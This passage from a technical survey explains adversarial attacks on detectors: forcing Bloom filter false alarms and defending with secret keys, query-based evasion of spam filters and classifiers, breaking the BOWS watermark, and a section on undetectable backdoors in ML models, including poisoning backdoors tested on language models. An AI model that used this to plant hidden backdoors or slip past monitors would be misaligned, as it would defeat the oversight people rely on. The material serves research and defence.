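Naor and Yogev's attack uses O(m/ε₀²) queries, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is the lowest error rate that m bits allow for n items. For a million addresses in 10 million bits, that is about 10^13 queries, ignoring the constant factor. The theorem shows that no compact filter is safe in principle without one-way functions, but it doesn't give a practical attack on a filter of this size. It also covers filters that answer partly at random or change their memory after each query.

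### How a secret key helps

If one-way functions exist, a simple change makes any Bloom filter resilient. The owner picks a secret key and uses it to scramble every input before storing or checking it. The scrambling is a pseudorandom permutation, so different inputs give different outputs, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell it from a random rearrangement of all possible inputs. Encryption algorithms such as AES are designed to work this way.

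A searcher can choose any input but can't control what reaches the filter. Two addresses that differ by one letter become strings with no visible relationship, so a false alarm on one doesn't help predict the result for the other. Each new query is therefore almost the same as a random draw. If an efficient searcher could do noticeably better, it could be used to tell the permutation from a random one, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient method can do so.

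Naor and Yogev proved that a filter with error rate ε that uses m bits can be protected with a key of λ bits, which raises its size to m + λ bits. No efficient searcher can then win with probability greater than ε plus a negligible amount, however many queries they have time to make. A 128-bit key adds almost nothing to a filter of 10 million bits. Naor and Yogev also built a version using the AES instructions in ordinary processors, and it ran about as fast as an unprotected filter.

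The key doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. A searcher who tries a million random addresses will still find about 1,000, but these don't help them find the next one. The key also doesn't stop a searcher from reusing the same false alarm, a problem others have addressed with filters that change after each mistake. If the key leaks, the protection disappears, because the searcher can then scramble candidates themselves.

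A searcher with unlimited computing power could try every key, so resisting one requires a different design. Naor and Yogev describe a filter that does this for a limited number of queries, t, using

O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits.

The filter stores a short fingerprint of each input, made by hash functions that behave exactly like random ones, but only for a limited number of inputs. Each query uses up some of this randomness. To save it, the filter compares fingerprints one bit at a time and stops at the first difference. Each bit has a one-half chance of differing, so a typical query needs only a couple of comparisons. The next query starts from a different bit, which spreads the use evenly across the bits.

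Resisting the search therefore takes a roughly constant number of extra bits of memory per query. If that constant were 1, resisting 10 million queries would double the minimum memory for the million addresses, from 10 million bits to 20 million. Resisting a billion would take about a billion bits, over six times the memory needed to store the addresses in full, which would produce no false alarms. Against this kind of searcher, a compact filter only makes sense if the owner can keep the number of queries fairly low.

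### Letting the searcher pass

In Naor and Yogev's game, the searcher has to name an input at the end, even if the queries have revealed nothing. Naor and Oved showed in *Bet-or-Pass* (2022) that this rule can hide a serious weakness. They call the original game the always-bet test and propose the bet-or-pass test, which is harder for a filter to pass because the searcher may decline to name an input. A correct bet earns 1/ε, a wrong one costs 1/(1 − ε), and passing earns nothing. A random guess is right with probability ε, so its expected profit is ε × 1/ε − (1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) = 0. A filter passes the test if no searcher can expect a profit noticeably above zero.

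For example, suppose the limit is ε = 1%. A filter normally has an error rate of 0.5%, but about one time in 200, the owner builds it wrong and it flags everything. A searcher who must bet wins about 1% of the time, so the filter passes the always-bet test. A searcher who can decline makes a few queries first, then bets and wins if every answer is a flag, and declines otherwise. Their expected profit is about 0.5, so the filter fails the test when declining is allowed.

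Naor and Oved describe an attack on a system with many web caches, each with its own filter. The attacker tests all the filters, finds the ones where they can be confident of a false alarm, and sends requests to those caches at the same time. The average error rate across the system may look acceptable, but the attack concentrates the errors into a short period, which could overload the system.

Naor and Oved proved that every filter that passes the bet-or-pass test also passes the always-bet test, but some filters pass only the always-bet test. They also showed that a modified version of one of Naor and Yogev's filters passes the bet-or-pass test if one-way functions exist, so the link with cryptography still holds. Whether scrambling the inputs with a secret key is enough remains unclear.

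The monotone test covers the whole sequence of answers. A filter passes if no searcher can make its false alarms look more frequent or more clustered than independent coin tosses with probability ε, by any measure that never falls when the number of false alarms goes up. Every filter that passes bet-or-pass also passes this test. In 2025, Lotan and Naor showed in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that the converse is false, by constructing a filter that passes every monotone test but fails bet-or-pass. They also proved that passing every monotone test implies passing always-bet, so bet-or-pass is the strictest of the three.

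### Filters that contain a trained classifier

Some newer filters save memory by adding a trained classifier. In a learned Bloom filter, the classifier gives each input a score. If the score is high enough, the filter flags the input immediately. Otherwise, a smaller backup Bloom filter checks it, so stored inputs with low scores are still flagged.

Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, point out that protecting the backup with a secret key is not enough. An input with a high score never reaches the backup, so a searcher only has to fool the classifier. A false alarm from a classifier, unlike one from a filter that scrambles its inputs, gives useful information about similar inputs. Earlier researchers had shown that changing a few bits of one false alarm could produce more. With a filter for malicious web addresses, an attacker could make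 a harmless address look suspicious by removing the "s" from "https".

The solution is to stop the classifier from flagging anything by itself. Almashaqbeh and colleagues use its score only to choose which of two ordinary Bloom filters, each with its own secret key, checks the input. High-scoring inputs go to one filter and the rest go to the other. Even a searcher who knows exactly how the classifier works and has tampered with its training data still has to find a false alarm in a keyed filter.

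Assuming that pseudorandom permutations exist, they proved that no efficient searcher can beat ε by more than a negligible amount, even with full access to everything except the keys. The new filter needs m + m_C + 2λ bits, where m is the size of the original learned filter, m_C is the size of its backup, and λ is the length of each key. A second design, based on keyed fingerprints, passes a version of the bet-or-pass test, but they left open whether it also meets the full-access standard.

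This defence depends on having a complete list of the inputs that the detector should flag. The keyed filters can check membership because the owner has already stored every member. The owner of a spam filter has no list of all future spam, and scrambling an email before classifying it would destroy the patterns that the classifier looks for. A secret key can still help such detectors in other ways, but these theorems don't cover those uses.

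### Errors that no efficient search can find

The assumption that protects a Bloom filter from attackers can also keep a classifier's owner from detecting an attacker's changes to it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering a few details.

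Their first theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then for every training method there is a backdoor that no efficient searcher can find by making queries. Even if an efficient searcher can query both the original classifier and the altered one, it can't find an input on which they differ without the key. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

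A searcher who went through the whole list of possible inputs would find these differences, but no efficient search will, whether it draws inputs at random or adapts to earlier answers. Testing the classifier on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor either, since it has almost no effect on the natural error rate.

Under that theorem, someone who inspects the classifier's code might still notice a backdoor, even though they couldn't find an input that activates it. A second theorem rules this out for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of randomly chosen features. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case, then no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, even with all its weights and training data. However, this backdoor is easier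 to copy, because anyone who sees it used once can use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both impossible to detect on inspection and impossible to copy.

Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. An undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from these, even though every input could be changed slightly to fool it. Therefore, no efficient test of a finished classifier could reliably certify that it was robust.

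These results concern errors that someone planted with a key, and ordinary errors can be much easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work showing that if inputs have d dimensions, a random input usually lies within a distance of about √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Anyone can look for the resulting errors without a key, and the attacks on image classifiers in the first section often find them quickly. So the theorems show that a detector can have errors even when a search finds none, but they don't make it likely that its accidental errors are hard to find.

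An owner who can't find a planted error in advance might still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model this problem as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function from some class and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but changes the answers on at most a small share q of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

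With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is 1 − Θ(q × VC), or one half if that is larger. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender is therefore almost certain to be right if q is much smaller than 1/VC. To achieve this, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably includes none of the altered inputs, and checks whether the new function gives the same answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with other samples and takes a majority vote.

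Learning may take too long for a defender with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. But they also proved that no efficient defence does noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers any function a computer can evaluate quickly. This second result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

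Defence is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. If all inputs are equally likely, an alteration that affects very few of them needs a very long branch in either the original tree or the altered one. A random input rarely follows a very long branch in a tree of moderate size, so the defender can reject any input that does, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

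How the attacker plants the error also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The training process must use those examples to learn the rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail to learn it. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker controls the random numbers used in training or edits the model directly.

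Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a rule that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, both stayed at chance. However, the result assumes the defender already has representative examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. These might come from testing or from investigating a past attack, and an attacker can make them harder to obtain by using very rare triggers.

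## Searching with yes-or-no answers only

A Bloom filter with a secret key scrambles its inputs, so a searcher who finds that it flags one address learns nothing about similar addresses. Most detectors don't scramble their inputs. For example, a spam filter that flags a message will usually still flag it with one word changed, and will let it pass only after several changes. A searcher can find the point where the answer flips even if the detector returns only "flagged" or "not flagged". A few of these points are often enough to work out which changes matter most.

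### Halving the distance to the boundary

Suppose a filter measures two features of each input, a and b, and flags the input when 3a + b is at least 10. The searcher doesn't know this rule, only that the filter flags (4, 2) and does not flag (0, 2). Since b is 2 in both, a boundary must lie somewhere between a = 0 and a = 4.

The searcher tries the midpoint, a = 2. The filter doesn't flag it, so the boundary lies between 2 and 4. They then try a = 3 and keep halving the range.

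| Query | a (with b = 2) | 3a + b | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | not flagged | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | flagged | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | not flagged | 2.5 and 3 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 10.25 | flagged | 2.5 and 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.625 | 9.875 | not flagged | 2.625 and 2.75 |
| 6 | 2.688 | 10.063 | flagged | 2.625 and 2.688 |
| 7 | 2.656 | 9.969 | not flagged | 2.656 and 2.688 |
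| 8 | 2.672 | 10.016 | flagged | 2.656 and 2.672 |
| 9 | 2.664 | 9.992 | not flagged | 2.664 and 2.672 |

The searcher never sees the third column. After nine queries, the range containing the true boundary, 2⅔, is 4/2⁹ wide, or about 0.008. Trying values in order, 0.01 apart, could have taken up to 400 queries. Making the answer a thousand times more precise would take ten more queries.

The searcher can then do the same with b, going back to (4, 2) and trying total reductions of 1, 2, 4 and then 8 until the answer changes. At b = −2 the total is exactly 10 and the filter still flags the input, but at b = −6 it does not. Halving the interval between those values nine times places the boundary within 0.01 of −2.

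Lowering b by 4 therefore has the same effect as lowering a by 1⅓, so a counts three times as much as b. If changing either feature by one unit takes one unit of effort, the easiest way to get past the filter is to lower a by just over 1⅓. Changing both features takes more effort. For example, lowering each by 1 also brings the total down to 10, but takes 2 units of effort. If changing a takes five times as much effort per unit as changing b, lowering a takes about 6.7 units of effort and lowering b takes 4, so lowering b is easier.

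A searcher who wants a false alarm rather than a miss starts from an input that the filter does not flag and uses the same kind of yes-or-no queries to look for the smallest change that gets it flagged.

### How many queries a linear detector needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked which detectors a searcher can beat in this way with a reasonable number of queries. In their model, each input is a list of n features. The searcher has one flagged input and one unflagged input, and can query any list of feature values. The searcher also has an ideal input, such as the spam message that would sell the most, and each departure from it has a cost. With a linear cost function, the cost of an input x is

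a(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − yₙ|,

where y is the ideal input and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit.

Lowd and Meek call a class of detectors "ACRE learnable" (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if a single algorithm can find an unflagged input of the lowest possible cost for every detector in the class and every cost function in a given family. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the number of digits needed to write down the detector and the two starting inputs. Doubling the number of features then multiplies the queries by at most a roughly constant factor, whereas exponential growth can square them. If the algorithm finds an input with a cost at most k times the minimum, the class is k-learnable.

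Some classes fail this test. Suppose a detector flags everything except two inputs, and the searcher has been given the less useful one. Every query returns "flagged" until the searcher hits the other input, so it can find that input only by luck or by trying everything.

Linear detectors are much easier. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results, and flag the input if the total is above a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that if the features can take any numerical value, linear detectors are (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero, so the searcher can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The algorithm has four steps:

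1. Turn the flagged input into the unflagged one by changing one feature at a time. When the answer flips, the feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most n queries.
2. Halve along that feature to find an unflagged input almost exactly on the boundary, then move one unit away from the boundary.
3. For each other feature, use doubling and halving to find how far it has to move to bring the input back to the boundary. A short distance means a large weight.
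4. Divide each feature's weight by its cost. Take the feature with the highest ratio and change it in the ideal input until the answer flips.

Many spam filters record only whether each word is present, so the searcher can't try values in between. Lowd and Meek proved that for such a filter, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But a searcher can find a good disguise without answering that question. If every change counts equally, they can always find one that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

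The searcher starts with a legitimate message that the filter lets through, and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam. Each difference is treated as a change to the spam. The searcher undoes any unnecessary change, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new change could replace, and stops when there are none left. The result has at most twice as many changes as the best disguise. If it had more, the most useful change in the best disguise would do more than the searcher's two least useful changes combined, so replacing those two with it would have worked and the search would not have stopped.

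Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer was mostly limited to changing words from a fixed list. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words on the list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
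|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

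More than half the runs came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. A shorter list cut the median number of queries at least tenfold, and disguising the spam took only a few more words. A thousand random words worked about as well as the thousand most common, so the spammer didn't need to know much about the filter to choose a list.

The table leaves out the runs in which the search never found a word that flipped the answer, which were 16% of those against the naive Bayes filter and 28% of those against the other. For this first step, the spammer could swap only words in the body of the two starting messages, and Lowd and Meek thought that another pair of messages would probably have worked. Ten thousand queries is a lot of test emails, although a program sending one a second would finish in under three hours if the email provider didn't notice.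 Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected a spammer who knew something about filters to need far fewer queries.

### One good input instead of the whole boundary

The algorithm for numerical features measures every weight, which amounts to copying the detector. This is practical because a linear detector's boundary is flat, so n measurements are enough to describe it. A curved boundary can be much harder to copy. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that the searcher often doesn't need to copy the detector.

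The result covers detectors for which either the flagged inputs or the unflagged ones form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Examples include linear detectors and anomaly detectors that flag any input beyond a certain distance from a typical one.

Suppose the flagged region is convex, the searcher's ideal input is inside it, and the cost function is linear. To learn whether any unflagged input has a cost of C or less, the searcher creates test inputs by changing a single feature of the ideal input, up or down, until the cost reaches C. With D features, this gives 2D inputs, which are the corners of the set of all inputs with a cost of C or less. Every other input in that set is a weighted average of the corners, so if the detector flags all the corners, convexity means it must flag the whole set. If the detector lets any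 corner pass, the searcher has found an unflagged input with a cost of C.

In the earlier example, the corners for a budget of 1 are (3, 2), (5, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3). The filter flags all four, so no disguise works within that budget. For a budget of 2, the corner (2, 2) passes. The smallest budget that allows a disguise is therefore between 1 and 2, and the searcher can narrow this range by repeatedly halving it.

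With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. If the searcher knows at the start that the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000, ten rounds are enough to get within 1% of it, or at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a version that scales better when the searcher wants more precision. For D features and L halvings, its number of queries grows with √L × D instead of L × D. They proved that in the worst case, any method needs at least D queries and at least L queries.

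Copying a convex boundary, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, because the region may have a huge number of faces and an accurate copy has to get most of them right. The searcher only needs one input whose cost is close to the lowest possible under every boundary that fits the answers so far. In the example, four queries ruled out every disguise with a cost of 1 or less, but the searcher still knew almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

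This shortcut depends on how the searcher measures cost. If cost is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal input, the inputs within a budget form a ball, which has no corners. The boundary might cut off a thin slice of the ball in any direction, and each query rules out only some of the directions. Nelson and colleagues proved that finding an input within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum can then take at least

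((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. To get within a factor of 2, this is over a million queries for 100 features and more than 10⁶² for 1,000. These are worst cases, and a real detector's boundary may be much kinder to the searcher. Some of the label-only attacks on image classifiers in the first section also measure changes by straight-line distance and succeed with thousands of queries, though nobody has shown that the changes they find are close to the smallest possible.

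The search is also harder if the unflagged region is convex, even with a linear cost function, because that region can touch the budget set between its corners even when all the corners are flagged. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk to sample points from the unflagged region. They cut the region through the centre of the sample, keep the side that could contain lower-cost inputs, and repeat. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the volume. For D features, this takes roughly D⁵ queries, which is polynomial but comes to about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

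For a searcher who wants false alarms, the two cases are reversed. If an anomaly detector's region of normal inputs is convex, a searcher trying to set it off from a normal input starts inside that region, so checking the corners is enough. An intruder who wants to pass as normal starts outside and needs the slower method. With a linear cost function, the known methods therefore find low-cost false alarms on such a detector much faster than low-cost misses.

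All these results assume the searcher can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues note that a real spammer has to submit an email, and it may be hard to write one with exactly the desired features. The spammer may also know only some of the features, or get unreliable answers.

### A contest to break a secret watermark

So far, the searcher has known what kind of rule the detector uses. Yes-or-no answers can also reveal the kind of rule, as a 2006 contest on digital watermarks showed. A watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to a picture to mark it as theirs. People normally can't see it, but a detector can find it.

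Research on watermark detectors and research on classifiers developed separately, and Quiring, Arp and Rieck point out in *Forgotten Siblings* that the two fields invented very similar attacks without noticing. In both fields, the searcher has an input x and looks for the smallest change t that makes the detector give the desired answer on x + t.

The Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest opened in December 2005. Its organiser, the European cryptography research network ECRYPT, published three watermarked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels but kept the watermarking method secret. Contestants could upload any picture to a website and learn whether the detector found the watermark in it. They had three months to remove the watermark from all three pictures with as little damage as possible.

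The organisers measured in decibels how close an altered picture was to the original, and required a score of at least 30. Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, calculates that changing every pixel by 8 of the 255 brightness levels gives a score just over 30. The website allowed 40 queries a day at first and 5,000 a day from January.

Craver, Atakli and Yu won this round and describe their approach in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007). They started by damaging the pictures as badly as they could without losing the watermark, which was the opposite of what the contest asked. They call a successful result a severe false alarm, meaning a picture so badly damaged that nobody would expect a watermark to survive, but which the detector still flags. They acknowledge that this stretches the usual meaning of "false alarm", since the picture did once carry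 the watermark. The term still fits because the owner wants to find copies of a picture, and an unrecognisable picture is hardly a copy.

Craver and colleagues use "super-robustness" to mean a watermark's ability to survive particular kinds of damage far beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. They consider it a security weakness because different kinds of watermark survive different kinds of damage. If a searcher damages a picture in a way that should destroy every kind of watermark but one, and the detector still flags the picture, the searcher has probably identified the kind in use.

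They suspected that the watermark used a common design, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers called DCT coefficients. One is the block's average brightness, and the other 63 are the strengths of ripple patterns within it. To test this, they changed the average brightness of every block as much as possible and left the other 63 numbers alone. The result scored about 4 decibels, and the detector still flagged it. Most other kinds of watermark would not have survived this change, so the watermark was very likely in those 63 numbers.

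Next, they erased groups of ripples from every block to see which ones the detector needed. They guessed that the designers had chosen a group that forms a simple shape, such as a triangle or square, when the 64 numbers are laid out in a grid. This left 12 numbers per block, or 49,152 in each picture. The guess proved right when the organisers published the method after the first round.

*Estimation of Information Hiding Algorithms and Parameters* (Craver, 2007), a report on the project for the US Air Force, describes some of the tests. Adding the same brightness to every pixel left the watermark intact, but turning the picture into a negative destroyed it. Flipping the signs of the coefficients also destroyed it, which showed that the detector used more than the coefficients' sizes.

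To remove the watermark, the team distorted the largest coefficients until the detector stopped flagging the picture, then restored them one at a time, keeping only the distortions needed to avoid detection. In the first picture, multiplying four of the 49,152 coefficients by 3.55 was enough. The team suspected that the detector's decoder, which read a long hidden message and compared it with a stored one, was unusually sensitive to a few large errors. Their average score of 39.22 decibels won the round.

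### Distance to the boundary as a score

Westfeld, who also took part, found another severe false alarm by dimming a picture of a strawberry. Repeatedly halving the search range showed that the detector stopped finding the watermark when the brightness fell to about 1.03% of the original, which left only four shades of grey. But at 0.76%, with three shades left and the picture looking black, the detector flagged it again. Halving always finds a point where the answer changes, but a line may cross the boundary several times, and the search does not reveal the other crossings. Westfeld thought that rounding might explain the extra crossing here, or that the designers had deliberately made the boundary random.

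After the organisers revealed the method, they kept the website open for another three months. Westfeld then measured how changes to individual coefficients affected the detector near its boundary, and combined the changes that helped. After about 100,000 queries per picture, the average score was about 58 decibels. More than 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and none changed by more than 4 brightness levels.

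Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, obtained similar scores without using knowledge of the method. Their search starts with a random pattern of changes and uses halving to find how strongly to apply it before the watermark disappears, which is the distance to the boundary in that direction. The searcher then alters the pattern slightly at one pixel and measures the distance again. Repeating this for many pixels lets the searcher learn which alterations shorten the distance and change the whole pattern accordingly. One round of this gave scores of 56 to 58 decibels.

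Halving therefore lets a searcher build a kind of score from yes-or-no answers, but each score takes about a dozen queries. Each picture has 262,144 pixels, so measuring the distance separately for every pixel would take millions of queries.

Comesaña and Pérez-González avoided the website's limit by running the detector on their own computers. They had found a public copy of the watermarking program, which needed only a secret key. They tried keys in order for nine days until key number 7,168 decoded all three pictures to the same message, "BOWS*". They were not competing, because one of them had helped to oversee the contest.

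Piva and Barni (2007), in *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest*, conclude that the sensitivity attack was the most successful. Sensitivity attacks, including these two searches, measure how the detector responds to small changes near its boundary.

### Growing a false alarm

Craver and colleagues had used their knowledge of watermarking to choose what to damage. After the contest, they looked for a way to build severe false alarms automatically. They considered a common type of detector that extracts n numbers from a picture and treats them as a vector f. It compares this with the watermark vector w by computing

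f · w / (|f| |w|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them, and flags the picture if the result is above a threshold τ. The flagged vectors form a cone around w. If τ is 0.5, the cone contains every vector within 60 degrees of w. The length of f makes no difference to the score, so the cone extends outwards forever.

The search adds random noise to a watermarked picture bit by bit, and Craver and colleagues call the growing chain of noise a "noise snake":

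1. Start with a vector J that the detector flags, taken from a watermarked picture.
2. Choose a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
3. Take a step from J in that direction, with a length equal to a fixed fraction of the current length of J.
4. Query the detector on the result. If the detector flags it, this becomes the new J. If not, discard the step and keep the old J.
5. Repeat from step 2.

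The best step length is a compromise, because short steps add little and long steps often leave the cone, so the searcher has to discard them. For a 60-degree cone, Craver and colleagues put the best step at about 16% of the snake's length with 1,000 features and 6% with 9,000.

After enough steps, the noise overwhelms the original picture, but the detector still flags the result. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so most steps push the snake sideways, away from w. It soon reaches the surface of the cone. From there, the detector accepts only steps that stay inside the cone, so the snake grows outwards along the surface.

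This makes it possible to measure the threshold. Take two long snakes, grown separately, and scale each of them and w to length 1. Since both snakes lie close to the surface of the cone, they have the form

X = τw + √(1 − τ²) u and Y = τw + √(1 − τ²) v,

where u and v are the sideways parts, also of length 1 and perpendicular to w. These come from independent noise, so they are nearly perpendicular to each other and u · v is close to zero. It follows that X · Y is close to τ², and the searcher can estimate τ by taking the square root. They never need to know w.

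Craver and colleagues tested this on a detector of their own with 500 features and a threshold of 0.5. Growing two snakes took 1,016 queries on average and gave threshold estimates close to 0.5. They could then estimate the number of features by adding random noise of two different lengths to a watermarked input and counting how often the detector still flagged it. They calculated how well each possible number of features fitted the two detection rates and chose the best fit.

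The threshold and the number of features also determine how often the detector flags a random vector. This is the share of all directions that lie inside the cone,

p = (Sₙ₋₁/Sₙ) × ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻² x dx,

where θ is the angle whose cosine is τ, and Sₙ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. For this detector, p is about 2.4 × 10⁻³³. A blind search would need about 4 × 10³² tries on average to set it off. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 13 million billion years.

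### Why starting inside the flagged region helps

A blind searcher has to land in the cone in a single jump. Almost every query returns "not flagged", which gives no hint about which way to go. The snake starts inside the cone, where a small step has a reasonable chance of staying inside. Both answers are then common enough to be informative, and the searcher keeps every successful step.

Coin tossing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The chance that 108 coins all land heads is about 3 × 10⁻³³, close to the detector's false alarm rate, so someone who has to toss all of them again after every failure will almost certainly never succeed. If they can keep the heads and toss only the tails again, they need about two tosses per coin, or 216 in total.

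The rate of 2.4 × 10⁻³³ is for random vectors, so it does not apply to a snake that starts from a watermarked picture. A searcher needs a flagged input to grow a snake, but the owners of watermarked pictures usually publish them, and a spammer can easily write a message that a filter will flag. Lowd and Meek likewise thought it reasonable, for most detectors, to assume that the searcher has one flagged input and one unflagged input.

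The searcher may also be able to estimate the watermark itself from the snakes. All of them contain the same component along w, while their sideways parts point in unrelated directions, so averaging many long snakes should mostly cancel the sideways parts and leave an estimate of w. Quiring and colleagues point out that someone with a good estimate of a watermark can add it to other pictures, which would let the searcher produce as many false alarms as they want.

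The method has been shown to work only on a fairly small detector. Craver and colleagues found that the number of queries needed to grow a useful snake is roughly proportional to the number of features. At the same rate per feature, growing two snakes for the contest's 49,152 features would take about 100,000 queries, or 20 days at 5,000 a day. The contest detector also used a different test, so its flagged region was not a simple cone and the formula for the threshold would not apply.

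People were much faster: Craver and colleagues needed only dozens of queries to identify the watermarking method in the contest, although removing the watermark took thousands more, which they submitted by hand. They attribute part of the difference to their knowledge of common watermarking methods. They could test a whole family of designs with one damaged picture, while each step of a snake tests one random direction.

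The two approaches can also work together. Craver notes that an estimate of "around 50,000 features" would have been enough to suggest the contest's design. Each picture has 4,096 blocks, so 12 numbers per block gives 49,152 features.

Craver suggests several ways for a detector's owner to prevent severe false alarms, such as limiting the size of the coefficients, rejecting pictures that don't look real, and comparing each picture with the original. Limiting the vector's length would cut off the cone and stop a snake from growing forever. But a searcher could still destroy all the parts of the picture that the detector ignores, while keeping the watermark intact, and learn from the result which parts the detector uses.

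## Searching with the detector's score

The detector in the BOWS contest returned only yes or no, so Comesaña and Pérez-González needed about a dozen queries each time they measured a picture's distance from the boundary. A detector that returns its score gives the searcher a similar measurement in one query. Scores also help a searcher who has no flagged input to start from, because they rank the inputs that the detector doesn't flag.

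Suppose someone wants to set off the square detector with four stray lines, one for each side of the square. A line drawn at random has a 1 in 100 chance of landing close enough to its side. If the detector outputs only yes or no, the searcher has to get all four lines right at once, which takes about 100 million tries on average. If it outputs a score that rises with each line in place, the searcher can redraw one line at a time and keep it when the score goes up. Each line then takes about 100 tries, so the whole square takes about 400.

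This works only if the score rises in stages. If it stayed flat until all four lines were in place, the searcher would need 100 million tries again.

### Evolutionary search and gradient search

Redrawing one line at a time is a form of hill climbing, which can get stuck. A picture may score higher than every picture that differs from it by one line and still fall short of the threshold. Evolutionary search makes this less likely by working on many candidates together, known as the population:

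1. Run the detector on every candidate and record the scores.
2. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest (selection).
3. Make new candidates by changing the survivors at random, or by combining parts of two survivors (variation).
4. Return to step 1. Each round is one generation.

If one candidate gets stuck, others in the population may still improve. The searcher needs the scores but doesn't need to know how the detector computes them, and the method still works if the score changes in jumps.

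Gradient search needs more access but can be much faster. The gradient of the score, ∇s(x), lists how quickly the score would rise if each number in the input x increased slightly. The searcher repeatedly replaces x with

x + η∇s(x),

where η is a small step size, so every number in the input moves at once in the direction that helps. For a neural network, a procedure called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in about the time of a few queries, but it requires the network's parameters.

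A searcher who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each number in the input, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so the simplest version of this method needs almost 200,000 queries for a single step. Gradients also don't help when the score is a count, such as the number of people a fingerprint matches, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is then zero.

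### Images that fooled early neural networks

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried both methods on image classifiers. A classifier with 1,000 classes works like 1,000 detectors, each with its own confidence score. The researchers evolved images to score highly in each class. They had hoped for recognisable pictures of the objects, but most of the images were unrecognisable.

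They used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet was trained to recognize handwritten digits on the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and it got 0.94% of ordinary test digits wrong. AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes on the 1.3 million training images in the ImageNet collection, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

The search kept the best image so far for every class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it and ran the network on the result. If the network scored the new image higher for any class than that class's current best, the new image replaced it. An image evolved towards one class could therefore become the starting point for another.

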